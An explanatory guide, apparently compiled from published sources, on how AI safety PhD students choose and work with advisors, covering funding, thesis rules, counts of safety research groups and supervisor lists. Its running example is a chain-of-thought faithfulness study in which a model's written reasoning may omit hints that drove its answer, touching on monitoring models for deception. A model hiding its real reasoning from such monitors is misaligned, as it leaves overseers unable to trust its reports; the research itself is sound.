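# Doctoral advising for PhD students who work on AI safety

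## What a PhD advisor controls and what a safety-focused student needs

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. A large part of it is alignment, which means trying to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look inside them to see how they reach their answers, or design safeguards that would work even if a model's goals turned out wrong. Most of the methods come from machine learning, and a PhD is a common way to learn to do independent research with them.

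A PhD student works under an advisor (called a supervisor in the UK and much of Europe), the professor formally responsible for the degree. Few professors focus their research on AI safety, so a safety-focused student, meaning one doing a PhD mainly to contribute to AI safety, often has an advisor who works on something else. How much this disadvantages the student depends on what the advisor controls and which research skills an advisor without an interest in safety can still teach.

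A student might want to study chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether the steps a language model writes before answering reflect the computation that produced the answer. One prospective applicant named this as a main interest in the discussion under *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post addressed to junior safety researchers. In a simple experiment, the student would give the model a question containing a hint towards a wrong answer, then check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its written steps mention the hint.

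### The advisor's powers, from admission to reference letters

Advisors' influence over admission varies widely. In many US computer science departments, a committee admits students, who choose an advisor afterwards. For a UK place funded by a professor's grant, the professor's opinion decides almost everything, according to one commenter on the same post. Even where students choose an advisor later, the advisory organisation Effective Thesis suggests in *Choosing the right PhD supervisor for you*, based on anecdotal evidence, that applicants benefit from having a professor who already wants to work with them. The faithfulness student may therefore have to convince someone with no interest in safety that the project is worthwhile before being admitted.

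Funding gives the advisor longer-lasting control over a student's work. Stanford Computer Science's *PhD Advising Guide* commits faculty to ensuring financial support for their advisees, often through research assistantships, as long as they make reasonable academic progress. In one UCSF doctoral programme, the research advisor pays the student, chairs the thesis committee and signs the forms on academic status, according to *Rotations and Academic Advising*. Faculty may also need their students' help to meet grant obligations. If the advisor's grant is for machine translation, the student has to fit the faithfulness study into that work or do it in the evenings. Portable funding reduces the advisor's control because the funder awards it to the student rather than through the advisor's grant.

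University rules partly govern how a student's topic is approved. Under the timetable in Stanford Computer Science's *PhD Frequently Asked Questions*, students present a thesis proposal to their full reading committee by the spring of their fourth year, when they have usually done much of the research. ETH Zurich checks earlier. Under its doctoral ordinance, *O sur le doctorat de l’EPF de Zurich*, students send a doctoral plan to their supervisor and a second supervisor before an aptitude interview that normally takes place within 12 months of provisional admission. Between such checkpoints, the advisor's temperament matters more than the rules. Most Stanford advisors fall somewhere between those who let students do whatever they like and those who make most of the important decisions themselves.

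A difference in interests between student and advisor is most likely to hurt the student through the regular feedback they get. Weekly meetings are common at Stanford, while University of Bristol's *Supervisory support and engagement* sets a minimum of one formal meeting a month. But how often they meet matters less than how much attention the advisor gives the work. Stanford Computer Science warns that professors engage more deeply with research that interests them personally, and a student who has drifted from the advisor's interests but still wants close involvement may have to change either the advisor or the project. Even if the advisor allows the faithfulness study, it may get less thought than a labmate's translation paper. Some advisors also restrict students' search for feedback elsewhere. On one lab's page, *PhD students*, a professor asks students to raise any plan for co-advising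 beforehand and allows at most two internships, provided they fit the student's research and leave room for collaboration with the lab.

In machine learning, the student who led the work is normally listed first on the paper and the advisor last. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, thinks an advisor's incentives on authorship match the student's reasonably well. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue that universities judge professors by their students' success, so professors have reason to want their students to publish well-recognised first-author papers. This incentive is the same whether or not the papers reduce any risk.

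Who judges the finished thesis depends on the country. At Stanford, the principal advisor sits on the reading committee that judges it, according to the university's *4.8.1 Doctoral Degrees, Dissertations & Dissertation Reading Committees*. The student proposes the committee's three to five members, and the department chair endorses them. The department may approve one reader from outside the faculty, or two on a committee of five, if each holds a PhD and is particularly well qualified on the topic. A student who studies faithfulness but has an advisor who works on translation could use an outside seat for a safety researcher from a company or another university.

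Under the University of Oxford's *Extract from the Policy and guidance on research degrees* (2024), the supervisor suggests examiners after consulting the student, who has no veto, and the university's board makes the final choice. The supervisor should not be an examiner. Anyone who has substantially co-authored or collaborated on the thesis should not be the internal examiner, and the student's recent close collaborators cannot be external examiners. Because AI safety is a small field, these rules could exclude the researchers best placed to judge a thesis on faithfulness, since the student may have already worked with them.

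The same split appears in who decides that a thesis is ready. At Stanford every member of the reading committee must approve the dissertation, and the advisor typically certifies the final version. At Oxford the student decides when to submit, after considering the supervisor's opinion, but must first pass two reviews, called transfer of status and confirmation of status. Supervisors at Bristol must make clear that their comments on a draft are only advisory. Elsewhere in Europe supervisors can have more power. A writer for the Swiss research magazine Horizons wrote that the imbalance between doctoral students and supervisors is vast partly because supervisors also mark the final thesis.

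Letters of recommendation extend the advisor's influence beyond the degree. Effective Thesis points out that the advisor's reputation affects how academic employers receive the letter. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *MIT Offers Financial Lifeline to Graduate Students Seeking Escape From Toxic Advisers* describes a student whose abusive advisor blocked a move to a better-suited programme by writing a negative reference. For the faithfulness student, an advisor who specialises in translation can write a warm letter about the experiments but can hardly vouch for the student's judgment about risk.

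### US programmes, UK and European posts, and Centres for Doctoral Training

US PhD programmes last about five years and often leave the choice of advisor open at first. Stanford's computer science department has unusually explicit rules for making that choice. New students work with a different professor each quarter of the first year, with the professor and the department splitting the cost of the assistantship equally, and must settle on a permanent advisor by the middle of the spring quarter. A second quarter with the same professor counts as a commitment. Students can still change advisors later, and the department attaches no stigma to this, naming diverging research interests as a typical reason. However, the student has to approach other faculty and find a professor who agrees to take them on and, usually, to fund them. Changing advisors before the qualifying exam, which students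 should pass by the end of the third year, is much less disruptive than changing after the thesis proposal, when the student has a committee and a body of work to rearrange.

MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support* gives a doctoral student who leaves an advisor up to one semester of funding that does not depend on any advisor. The programme focuses on unresolved conflict, such as bias or harassment. MIT asks for no proof, but the programme is not meant for a student who merely finds the advisor's research problems unimportant.

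A PhD in the UK or Europe is shorter and often ties the student to one supervisor or grant from the start. The European University Association recommends three to four years of full-time study. However, Times Higher Education reported an older survey of 311 institutions in which 34 per cent of candidates had not finished within six years. A studentship in the University of Nottingham's *Multidisciplinary Research in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pays a stipend of £21,805 a year for 42 months. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, requires supervisors to help students submit within the funded period. A student who discovers in the second year that the project was the wrong one has little time to start again.

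Changing supervisor remains possible throughout, but the student needs more people's consent. At Bristol, the head of school may appoint a replacement once the student and supervisor have tried to resolve the problem. University of Bristol's *Navigating challenges in the supervisory relationship* lists the funder's requirements and the new supervisor's ability to handle the project among the considerations. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Change of thesis supervisor* requires the old supervisor's withdrawal, the new one's acceptance and an application to the programme's academic committee. These procedures are meant for continuing the same project under a new supervisor. The faithfulness student on a translation grant wants to change the project instead, and may find it easier to ask for an additional supervisor. Newcastle University's *Change of Supervisor* recommends adding one when a project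 takes a new direction and needs expertise the original team lacks.

Some European programmes let students start before choosing a topic or an advisor. In a Max Planck computer science programme, students need not commit to either until the end of a preparatory phase, according to the Max Planck Society's *Program Structure*. Written rules on appointing supervisors are now the norm. *Doctoral education in Europe today* (Marti and Peneoasu, 2025) surveyed leaders at 217 universities in 37 countries. Ninety per cent of respondents had such rules or guidelines, according to Times Higher Education's *Doctorates more professionalised, candidate status still unclear*. A student can ask to see a university's rules before accepting a place.

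The UK's Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs) fall somewhere between the two. A CDT admits and funds PhD students as a cohort around a theme. In its call for AI centres, UKRI offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 CDTs. Each would train five yearly cohorts from 2024–25 on four-year doctorates, with taught courses and a pool of around 20 to 40 supervisors. Applicants to the University of Bristol's centre in practice-oriented AI submit a one-page case study of what a project might look like, and don't have to nominate a supervisor or write a research proposal, according to its admissions page, *Applications*. *More information about the DDES DTE for 2026/27* (2025) describes another UK cohort programme, in which students spend part of the first year on small projects with different supervisors, and the thesis proposal and supervisory team are settled at the end of it.

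In a centre of that kind, the first year is the time to change one's mind. After that, the university's ordinary procedure applies, with about three funded years left. Not every CDT works this way. The UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Decision Making for Complex Systems' *How to apply* tells applicants to select a project before they apply, so its students are in much the same position as those who join a single supervisor's grant.

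### Whether a project will work, and whether its result would matter

A thesis can pass the formal checks without having any bearing on AI risk. Stanford requires an original contribution to scholarship, and Oxford's examiners look for a significant contribution to the field. A safety-focused student has to learn to judge whether a project is feasible, meaning that it will produce a clear result with the time and equipment available, and whether that result would be important for safety. Judging importance requires a theory of impact, which is an account of how a research result would reduce risk from AI.

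Gleave and colleagues claim that a PhD trains students very well to judge whether an idea is promising, but does very little to train them to judge whether it is important. They base the first claim on the speed of feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets a verdict every week, with reasons, and can later compare the mentor's prediction with the experimental result. Students can't check their judgments of importance this way, because no experiment shows at the end of the semester whether a paper made a catastrophe less likely. Academic rewards mostly do not depend on that either.

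A good professor of natural language processing with no interest in safety could help a great deal with the feasibility of the faithfulness project. They could help the student work out whether planted hints change the model's answers often enough to measure, whether a comparison without hints rules out ordinary mistakes, and how many models and repeated runs are needed to support the claim. Gleave considers habits like using baselines, several random seeds and confidence intervals a real strength of PhD training, and finds them often missing from the work of safety researchers without that training.

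A safety advisor, a professor whose own research programme is aimed at AI safety, would press on the theory of impact. For example, the student might expect developers who read models' written reasoning for signs of deception to learn from the study that this reasoning often leaves out what drove the answer, stop treating clean reasoning as proof of good behaviour, and add other checks. Each step can fail. A model that omits a hint on a trivia question may still have to write out its steps to carry out a long and harmful plan, in which case the experiment would provide little evidence about the danger that motivated it. The result may also not carry over from the small models a university can afford to the ones that companies deploy. A study with both problems could still make a good paper. The language-processing professor could raise the second problem, since it is partly technical, but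 has had no particular reason to think about the first.

Gleave makes an exception for programmes where other students or academics care about alignment. A student there will probably get practice at judging importance, whatever the advisor's field. He recommends a reading group in which one member explains and defends an outside researcher's agenda and the others then debate it. Some Centres for Doctoral Training could bring such people together by design. SAINTS, one of the proposals that UKRI (2023) summarised, made AI safety the theme of the whole centre. UKRI also expects every AI centre to teach students to plan for impact, but it means academic, economic, social and environmental impact in general, so a student could complete that training without considering harm from advanced AI.

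All of this evidence is testimony, since Gleave's co-authors drafted the essay from informal conversations with him and nobody in the discussion that followed offered a measurement. Commenters mostly disputed the favourable half of the claim. One, with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students spend under 1 per cent of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. Another thought that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing. Gleave sympathised with much of the second complaint, but replied that plenty of students with a flawed advisor had become decent researchers because they also learned from labmates, postdocs, classes and peer reviewers. In line with this view, he advises students to write up their best ideas as one- or two-page proposals, ask safety researchers whether the result would matter, and ask AI researchers outside safety whether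 the project is tractable and technically interesting.

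## How many professors supervise safety research, and how to find them

A safety advisor could judge the importance of a student's ideas every week, but few professors have organised their research around severe risks from AI. The number depends on what one counts. A 2025 count of staff at safety organisations includes only about fourteen university groups. In a 2026 count of conference papers, about one in twelve of those accepted that year were on AI safety.

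### Few research groups, many papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 organisations doing technical safety research. The 67 still active have the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, about double the author's estimate for 2022. The list includes companies, nonprofits, a government institute and universities, but gives no separate total for universities. Fourteen of the active groups are led by professors at universities and have more than one member. Together they have 125 people, about a fifth of the field. This count excludes a New York University group that closed in 2024, a student team at Harvard, a one-person entry, and a borderline case, a five-person interdisciplinary group called ACS.

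The Stanford Center for AI Safety is the largest of the fourteen groups, with 20 people, but it is not one professor's group. Its *Our People* page lists affiliated faculty in aeronautics, management science and computer science, including an emeritus professor. The other thirteen groups average eight people. Twelve of the fourteen are in the US, including three at Berkeley and two at MIT.

The author estimated each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and described the final number as "an intuitive guess". Readers noticed that one organisation was listed twice and thought the figure for Google DeepMind was too low. One reader noticed that the 2025 edition gave higher numbers for earlier years than the 2022 edition had, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The author attributed part of the increase to a simpler model,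 which assumes that each organisation has been its present size since its founding year.

The paper count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, where publishing matters most for careers in the field. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It labelled 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety (0.3 per cent), and 999 of the 11,979 from 2026 (8.3 per cent). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

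The researchers then searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in each paper's full text for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list they had drawn up. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that they could retrieve, 150 (about 16 per cent) had such a link, compared with five of nine in 2019. Across all years, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, and 10 acknowledge the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

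These figures exclude workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a great deal of safety research appears. The line between safety and reliability is also fuzzy, and a paper's title and abstract often aren't enough to classify it. The researchers did not score papers for relevance to severe risks, because they found language models poor at judging it. They estimated that their search had missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share from 16 to between 17 and 18 per cent.

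### Why the two counts can both be right

A professor can put their name on a safety paper without building a group around safety. Suppose the translation professor lets the faithfulness student run the study, and ICML accepts the paper with the professor as last author. The classifier would probably label it a safety paper, but the professor would still run a translation lab, and there would be no reason to list that lab in the growth analysis. Several hundred professors who each have one or two students working on safety topics could have produced most of the 804 papers from 2026 that had no link to a safety organisation or funder.

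Having or lacking a link is weak evidence about any single professor. A professor who worries about human extinction but pays students from a government grant would have no link, while accepting safety money for a paper they would have written anyway would give a professor one.

Another survey of the literature supports this reading, though it rests on one newcomer's opinion. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader started with about 350 papers and collected some 8,000 more that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read and summarised those it confidently classed as safety, producing a database of almost 4,000 papers. The former trader thinks most are not substantive, because academics write them to win citations and jobs rather than to make a catastrophe less likely.

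Stigma helps explain why so few professors built safety research groups. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". He has also told Canada's parliament that human extinction from AI was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. US federal agencies have also had little interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer. Because a research group takes years to build, today's groups partly reflect which professors were willing to accept the stigma and able to find funding several years ago.

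The number of students who want to work on AI safety has grown faster than the number of research groups that could take them. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who was about to become a professor at Boston University, told the publication Transformer that safety was a very hot topic and that "Academia is not hurting for students." Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

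Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in a 2024 paper that demand from students for advisors, and from funders for people to fund, had pushed some professors of natural language processing into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a model. This is direct testimony that professors take up safety topics for ordinary academic reasons, but it comes from two researchers describing one subfield.

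Some observers expected this pattern. In 2023 a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam forecast in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that universities would take a growing share of the field. A commenter predicted that most of the new work would concern near-term problems, because established conferences want authors to demonstrate that something works, and found it hard to imagine anyone publishing enough there on extinction risk to fill a dissertation. The surge in papers fits the student's forecast, although a count of papers can't show whether universities have grown faster than companies.

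### Departures to companies and cuts to admissions

The supply of advisors also shrinks when professors leave. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin documented 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. That is about 14 a year across all of AI. Of the professors who left, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded startups.

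Moves to industry accelerated around 2017, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which links publication records to US Census Bureau data on 42,000 AI researchers. Pay for the top 1 per cent of earners in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries reached only $392,000. Young researchers drove the increase. Schneier on Security's essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model fitted to nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Many of these younger researchers would otherwise be starting new groups. Companies also recruit people before they become professors. By mid-2025, new PhDs in AI-related fields were getting offers in the high six and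 even seven figures, according to *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025).

The evidence for 2026 is mostly journalists' counts and named cases. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta. It was unclear whether Koyejo would continue to teach, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese-language article that draws on reporting by The Information. In the same article, Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year. He expected most colleagues who had gone to AI companies on academic leave to stay at those companies. The Atlantic roughly tallied at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), also in Chinese.

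Safety researchers have their own reason to move to industry. When Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she said that safety research on the most advanced models needed data, computing power and a budget, according to 爱范儿.

Departures may still not be the main cause of the scarcity. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined why US computer science departments had too few people to teach AI. It found little evidence that moves to industry had distorted the academic job market, and the number of new PhDs entering academia each year had stayed roughly constant. It concluded that universities had not created enough posts to keep up with student demand.

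CSET studied teaching across all of computer science, and did so before the departures of 2026. Among fourteen safety groups, a single departure removes 7 per cent of the total, so poaching could matter more here than in computer science as a whole. But CSET's explanation probably applies to safety too, since companies can't hire away professors for whom universities never created posts. Universities are now creating posts in at least one neighbouring field. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly rising demand for professors who specialise in the philosophy of AI. That may help a student writing a philosophical thesis, but not one who needs an advisor for experiments on language models.

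Professors who stay may have fewer places to offer. Doctoral admissions at 55 major US research universities fell by 15 per cent between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, the second substantial drop in a row, according to Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*. Applications from international students fell by 21 per cent. Universities also admitted fewer domestic students, although domestic applications rose by 3 per cent.

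Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding. They attribute the cuts to uncertainty over federal grants. Some universities now let departments admit students only if the money is secured. Others have paused doctoral admissions entirely in fields including AI. The 15 per cent figure covers all subjects, so the change in machine learning could be smaller or larger.

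### A rough estimate of yearly places

The number of PhD places each year is the number of groups multiplied by the number of new students each group admits. A group of nine might have five PhD students, with postdocs, engineers and visitors making up the rest. If a PhD takes five years, one student finishes each year and a new one replaces them, so fourteen groups would have fourteen places a year. Each row of the table changes one or more of these assumptions.

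| Assumption | Groups or professors | New students each per year | Places per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor-led groups in the growth analysis, at constant size | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| The same groups, with admissions down 15 per cent | 14 | 0.85 | 12 |
| The same groups, each admitting two students | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Twice as many groups, if the growth analysis missed half | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| Everyone on two public lists of supervisors, half of them admitting one student | 103 | 0.5 | about 50 |
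| Labs behind the 804 papers without a safety link, at three papers per lab, half of them admitting one student to work on safety | 268 | 0.5 | about 130 |

None of the intake figures comes from admissions records. The last row is especially uncertain, because some papers come from several labs and some were written by companies. The estimates depend far more on which professors are counted than on the admissions cuts. A student who insists on a safety advisor is competing for roughly 10 to 30 places worldwide, some of which will go to applicants with other interests. There may be a hundred or more places for a student willing to join any lab that publishes on safety topics, but most would be with advisors who don't share the student's main concern.

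Cuts also fall unevenly, which an average doesn't show. If one department pauses admissions, every group in it loses its places for that year, and three of the fourteen groups are at Berkeley.

Mentors outside universities can fill only part of the gap. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that safety organisations were also short of senior people who could supervise. Even with money available, each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring got worse.

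### Supervisor lists and their errors

The quickest way to start a search is with existing lists. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names 58 people and groups them by area, with 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability, and only two under the alignment of several AI systems that interact. *AI Existential Safety Community*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, listed 64 faculty members in November 2026. Only 19 people are on both lists, so a student who reads just one will miss many of the 103 names.

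Professors apply to join the Institute's list themselves. This is an advantage over the earlier spreadsheets, which were hard to find and, as *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* pointed out, left it unclear whether the people listed wanted to be known for safety work. But the Institute also offers members funding for graduate students, which gives professors with only a mild interest in safety a reason to sign up. The list is growing quickly. It is sorted by first name, and the number of entries up to Stuart Russell rose from 29 in the Future of Life Institute's version of April 2024 to 55 in November 2026.

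Someone on a list may not be able to supervise a particular thesis. The Institute's members include a visiting law professor and a lecturer at an observatory. The 80,000 Hours list includes a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which does not award PhDs.

Lists also go out of date, because professors move and nobody has to update their entries. Both lists and the growth analysis place David Krueger at the University of Cambridge. He is now at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute in the same city, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, which dates his appointment to a Canadian research chair to 2025. An applicant who relied on any of the three outdated sources could spend months preparing an application to the wrong university.

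Descriptions of research also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute's page on David Krueger lists his main interests as foundation models, generalisation and learning human preferences, while CIFAR describes research on AI agents and language models, alongside governance and public advocacy.

There are other cases like Krueger's. Both lists include Samuel Bowman at New York University, though his alignment group there closed in 2024, according to the growth analysis. Both also give Anca Dragan's post at Berkeley without mentioning her job at Google DeepMind. Professors with company jobs may still take students, but applicants need to ask.

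New or less connected professors are often missing from both lists. Saphra, Shi Feng of George Washington University and Yaodong Yang of Peking University are on neither, although the growth analysis includes Feng's and Yang's groups among the fourteen.

Organisations that maintain such resources can close. Arkose, a nonprofit that advised machine learning researchers on moving into safety, built a database of safety professionals that users could filter by institution and role. It shut down in 2025 after failing to find funding, as its staff announced in *Arkose is closing*. A copy of its website still offers free 30-minute calls.

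### Recent papers and current students

Recent papers show more reliably what a professor works on now. The student studying faithfulness could begin with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which organises about 800 links so that newcomers can see who works on what. Its contributors spent only about two hours on each entry, so it is better for finding names than for judging the work. *The Guardrail* covers newer research. It collects preprints daily and uses a language model to pick out those relevant to safety.

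From there the student can look up the last author of each relevant paper, who is usually the advisor, and check that person's current university page. The professor's other papers from the past two years help show whether the work is a lasting interest. Three papers on faithfulness, each with a different student as first author, suggest a research programme. A single faithfulness paper among twenty on translation more likely reflects one student's initiative, and the professor may not plan to continue the work once that student leaves. The papers' introductions and acknowledgements also offer hints about why the group did the work and who paid for it, although neither is conclusive.

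Job advertisements can help find groups that the lists miss, particularly in Europe, where universities often advertise PhD posts individually. In 2026 the effective altruism community's *Opportunities Board* listed AI safety PhD positions in Tübingen, Germany, a city with no entry on either supervisor list.

Current students can tell an applicant what web pages leave out. Before writing a full application, the faithfulness student could email two or three members of the group and ask whether the professor is taking students next year, whether the professor plans to go on leave or take a company job, and who else in the group works on safety. The last question matters even when the professor has several good safety papers. If the students who wrote them are all about to graduate, a newcomer could be the only person in the lab working on safety.

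## Choosing an advisor and judging an offer

A student with a list of possible advisors still has to work out which of them would be good to work for, and many students get this wrong. In HEPI's *PhD Life* (2020), a survey of PhD students in the UK, 23 per cent said they would choose a different supervisor if they were starting again.

Gleave and colleagues suggest judging a PhD place by the supervisor's research ability, mentoring ability and interest in AI safety, and by how much freedom the student has to choose projects. They don't rank these criteria, and a professor can easily meet some but not others. For example, a famous interpretability researcher who cares a great deal about safety may still be a poor mentor if they see each student only once a month.

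Applicants can judge a professor's quality as a researcher by reading their papers, checking how often other researchers cite them and asking academics in the field. Effective Thesis cites a study in which students of future prizewinners were almost six times as likely to become stars in their field as equally talented students of other professors. But applicants can't know who will win a prize, and "equally talented" is hard to establish when the best students choose the best labs. Effective Thesis also thinks a supervisor's skill in the method a student wants to master may matter more than knowledge of the topic, provided the supervisor is open to the topic. By that standard, a careful experimentalist in natural language processing is a serious option for the faithfulness student.

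Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, or about 26 hours a year, although a few very quick independent learners manage with less. He was discussing people who do research outside any institution and struggle to find a mentor, so a PhD student should treat this figure as a minimum.

Most students seem to want more than that. Nature (2025) surveyed over 3,700 doctoral students, and about half got less than an hour a week with their supervisor. Of those, 69 per cent were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with about 82 per cent of students who got more time. The gap was wider among the 568 US respondents, at 65 against 83 per cent (Nature Portfolio, 2025). In the Belgian data from F.R.S.-FNRS's *supervision during phd*, the odds of students saying they met their supervisor as often as they wanted were less than a tenth as high for those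 who met once or twice a month as for those who met weekly. A student on Gleave's minimum would be in the less satisfied group in all three comparisons. The surveys can't show that meetings cause satisfaction, because supervisors may see more of students whose work is going well, and unhappy students may avoid their supervisors.

### From a shortlist to an offer

The search starts with the supervisor lists and recent papers described earlier. Effective Thesis suggests first checking that each professor is taking students in the coming cycle, and keeping a spreadsheet of each programme's location, research fit and funding.

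The next step is to read two or three of each professor's recent papers closely. Pablo Moreno, a PhD student on a panel that AI Safety Support hosted in November 2021, recommended asking why each paper is important. The papers also give some evidence about the group's research habits. An applicant can check whether the experiments have a sensible baseline, whether the group ran them more than once, and whether the results support the abstract's claims.

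In the UK, applicants normally contact a faculty member and work out a topic before they apply (Gleave, 2020, *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*), but some programmes elsewhere forbid contact before a formal application. Rachel Freedman, another panellist, said that some professors don't want to hear from students until the university has accepted them, and that a professor's website usually makes this clear.

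Where applicants are allowed to contact a professor, a couple of paragraphs are enough. Effective Thesis recommends asking a clear question early in the message, briefly explaining the research question and why it matters, and including a line on funding. If the professor doesn't reply, the applicant should write once more after a week or two and then move on. Freedman advised applicants to present their interests as an extension of the professor's recent work. The student interested in faithfulness might write to the professor who works on translation about a paper in which a model explains its word choices, and propose testing whether those explanations reflect what the model relied on.

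Applicants disagree about how openly to mention AI risk. Stephen Casper, also on the panel, thought that most safety topics can be framed as near-term problems, and that applicants should be as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models as about artificial general intelligence. This is a sensible way to open a conversation, but a student who never mentions the real motive can't find out whether the professor would support the work, so the student needs to raise it before accepting an offer. In a 2020 guide, Gleave estimated that most advisors will let students work on safety at least part-time, especially later in the PhD, and told applicants to check beforehand.

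Effective Thesis gives more weight to students' accounts of supervision than to the professor's. Students know how supervision has worked recently, which may differ from the professor's description of how it is supposed to work. The table lists some suggested questions with invented example answers.

| Question | Whom to ask | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times did you meet your advisor alone last month, and for how long? | Current students | "Four times, about an hour each. She had read my draft." | "He travels a lot, but he's very responsive on chat." |
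| What happened the last time you proposed your own idea? | Current students | "He thought it would fail, told me why, and suggested a two-day test." | "We mostly take projects from the grant." |
| What did the group do when a result didn't hold up? | Current and former students | "We pulled the submission and reran everything." | "We reported the runs that worked." |
| Has anyone left without finishing, and could I talk to them? | Professor and former students | A name, and roughly the same story from both | A change of subject |
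| Could I spend my second year on faithfulness, and who would pay for it? | Professor | "Yes, from my unrestricted money, if you finish the translation study first." | "We can discuss that once you're here." |
| Would you support a second supervisor who works on safety? | Professor | "Yes. I'd want to meet them first." | "My students don't need one." |
| Do you expect to be here in three years, and what happens to your students if you move? | Professor | "I may take leave in 2028. Two colleagues have agreed to cover." | "I never plan that far ahead." |

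Current students may be guarded, particularly in writing, because they still need the advisor's reference letter. Former students have less reason to be. Professors also tend to introduce applicants to happy students, so it helps to find a few others through the author lists of older papers. If it can be arranged, a short project with the professor before the PhD gives both sides better evidence than an interview.

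### A good advisor outside safety, or a weaker one inside it

The main disagreement in the published advice is over how much an advisor's interest in safety should count. Gleave's 2020 guide told applicants to weigh programme quality more heavily than the chance to work on topics they considered important. He argued that only top universities have professors across the whole range of AI, and that students often change topics. Much of what students learn also comes from talking to other students. Since researchers are much more productive at the end of a PhD than at the start, the early years may be better spent learning than trying to have an impact.

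All four students on the 2021 panel leaned the same way, to different degrees. Almost nobody at Moreno's university knew about AI safety. His first priority was a good supervisor, because that makes a huge difference to burnout and support. He then looked for someone who was open to new topics and would let him attend safety camps and conferences. If he couldn't work directly on safety, he would choose a supervisor who could teach him useful skills, such as reinforcement learning.

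Casper thought students could care too much about finding an advisor who worked explicitly on safety. In his view, a lot of research on deep networks, AI policy and algorithmic justice was already relevant, and differed from explicit safety papers mainly in its framing. He also thought students paid too little attention to the other people in the lab.

Lewis Hammond knew several people who wanted careers in safety but were doing other AI research during their PhDs to build their skills first. For undergraduate research, he said students should "fairly strongly prioritise" good advisors and projects over relevance to safety. He also wished he had looked harder at who else was in the lab, because postdocs do much of the supervising when a professor is busy or famous.

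Freedman had applied to top US programmes because that was where the known safety research was. By 2021 so many other labs accepted safety topics that Freedman advised looking for a good adviser, good collaborators and relevant topics, wherever they were. Freedman was also surprised, though less so, by how short of money the department at Berkeley was. At times it lacked enough desks and working Wi-Fi, but knowing this earlier would probably not have changed the decision to go there.

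More recent accounts give more weight to the advisor's interests. In late 2024, a commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* told an applicant who had drawn up a list of universities to think more about advisors with aligned interests. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, describes academics who often react to an idea by first asking whether it would make a popular paper. The author warns against places without an active safety community or AI industry, because contact with people who might use the research helps students choose better ideas. But the author thinks a great mentor matters most for how much a student learns.

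Casper's point about framing applies better to some topics than others. A study of how to make image classifiers robust may need only a new introduction to become a safety paper. The faithfulness experiment needs more than that. Its whole design might have to change, because it's unclear whether trivia questions can stand in for dangerous plans.

A student can get criticism of a project's theory of impact from outside the lab more easily than weekly help with experiments. A safety researcher elsewhere can read a two-page proposal and raise objections in an hour, but nobody outside the lab is likely to look at a student's failed runs every week for five years. For most students, this favours the better mentor over the advisor more interested in safety, as long as the mentor will let them do the work, since outside criticism can't improve a project that the advisor forbids.

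The argument is weaker for a student who expects transformative AI within a few years, because learning first and contributing later only makes sense if there is enough time to contribute. One commenter on Gleave's essay thought that people motivated by existential risk should not do a PhD unless it contributes directly to alignment. The argument is also weaker for students with no outside critic, who could spend years getting good at answering questions that don't matter.

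### Hands-off and directed supervision

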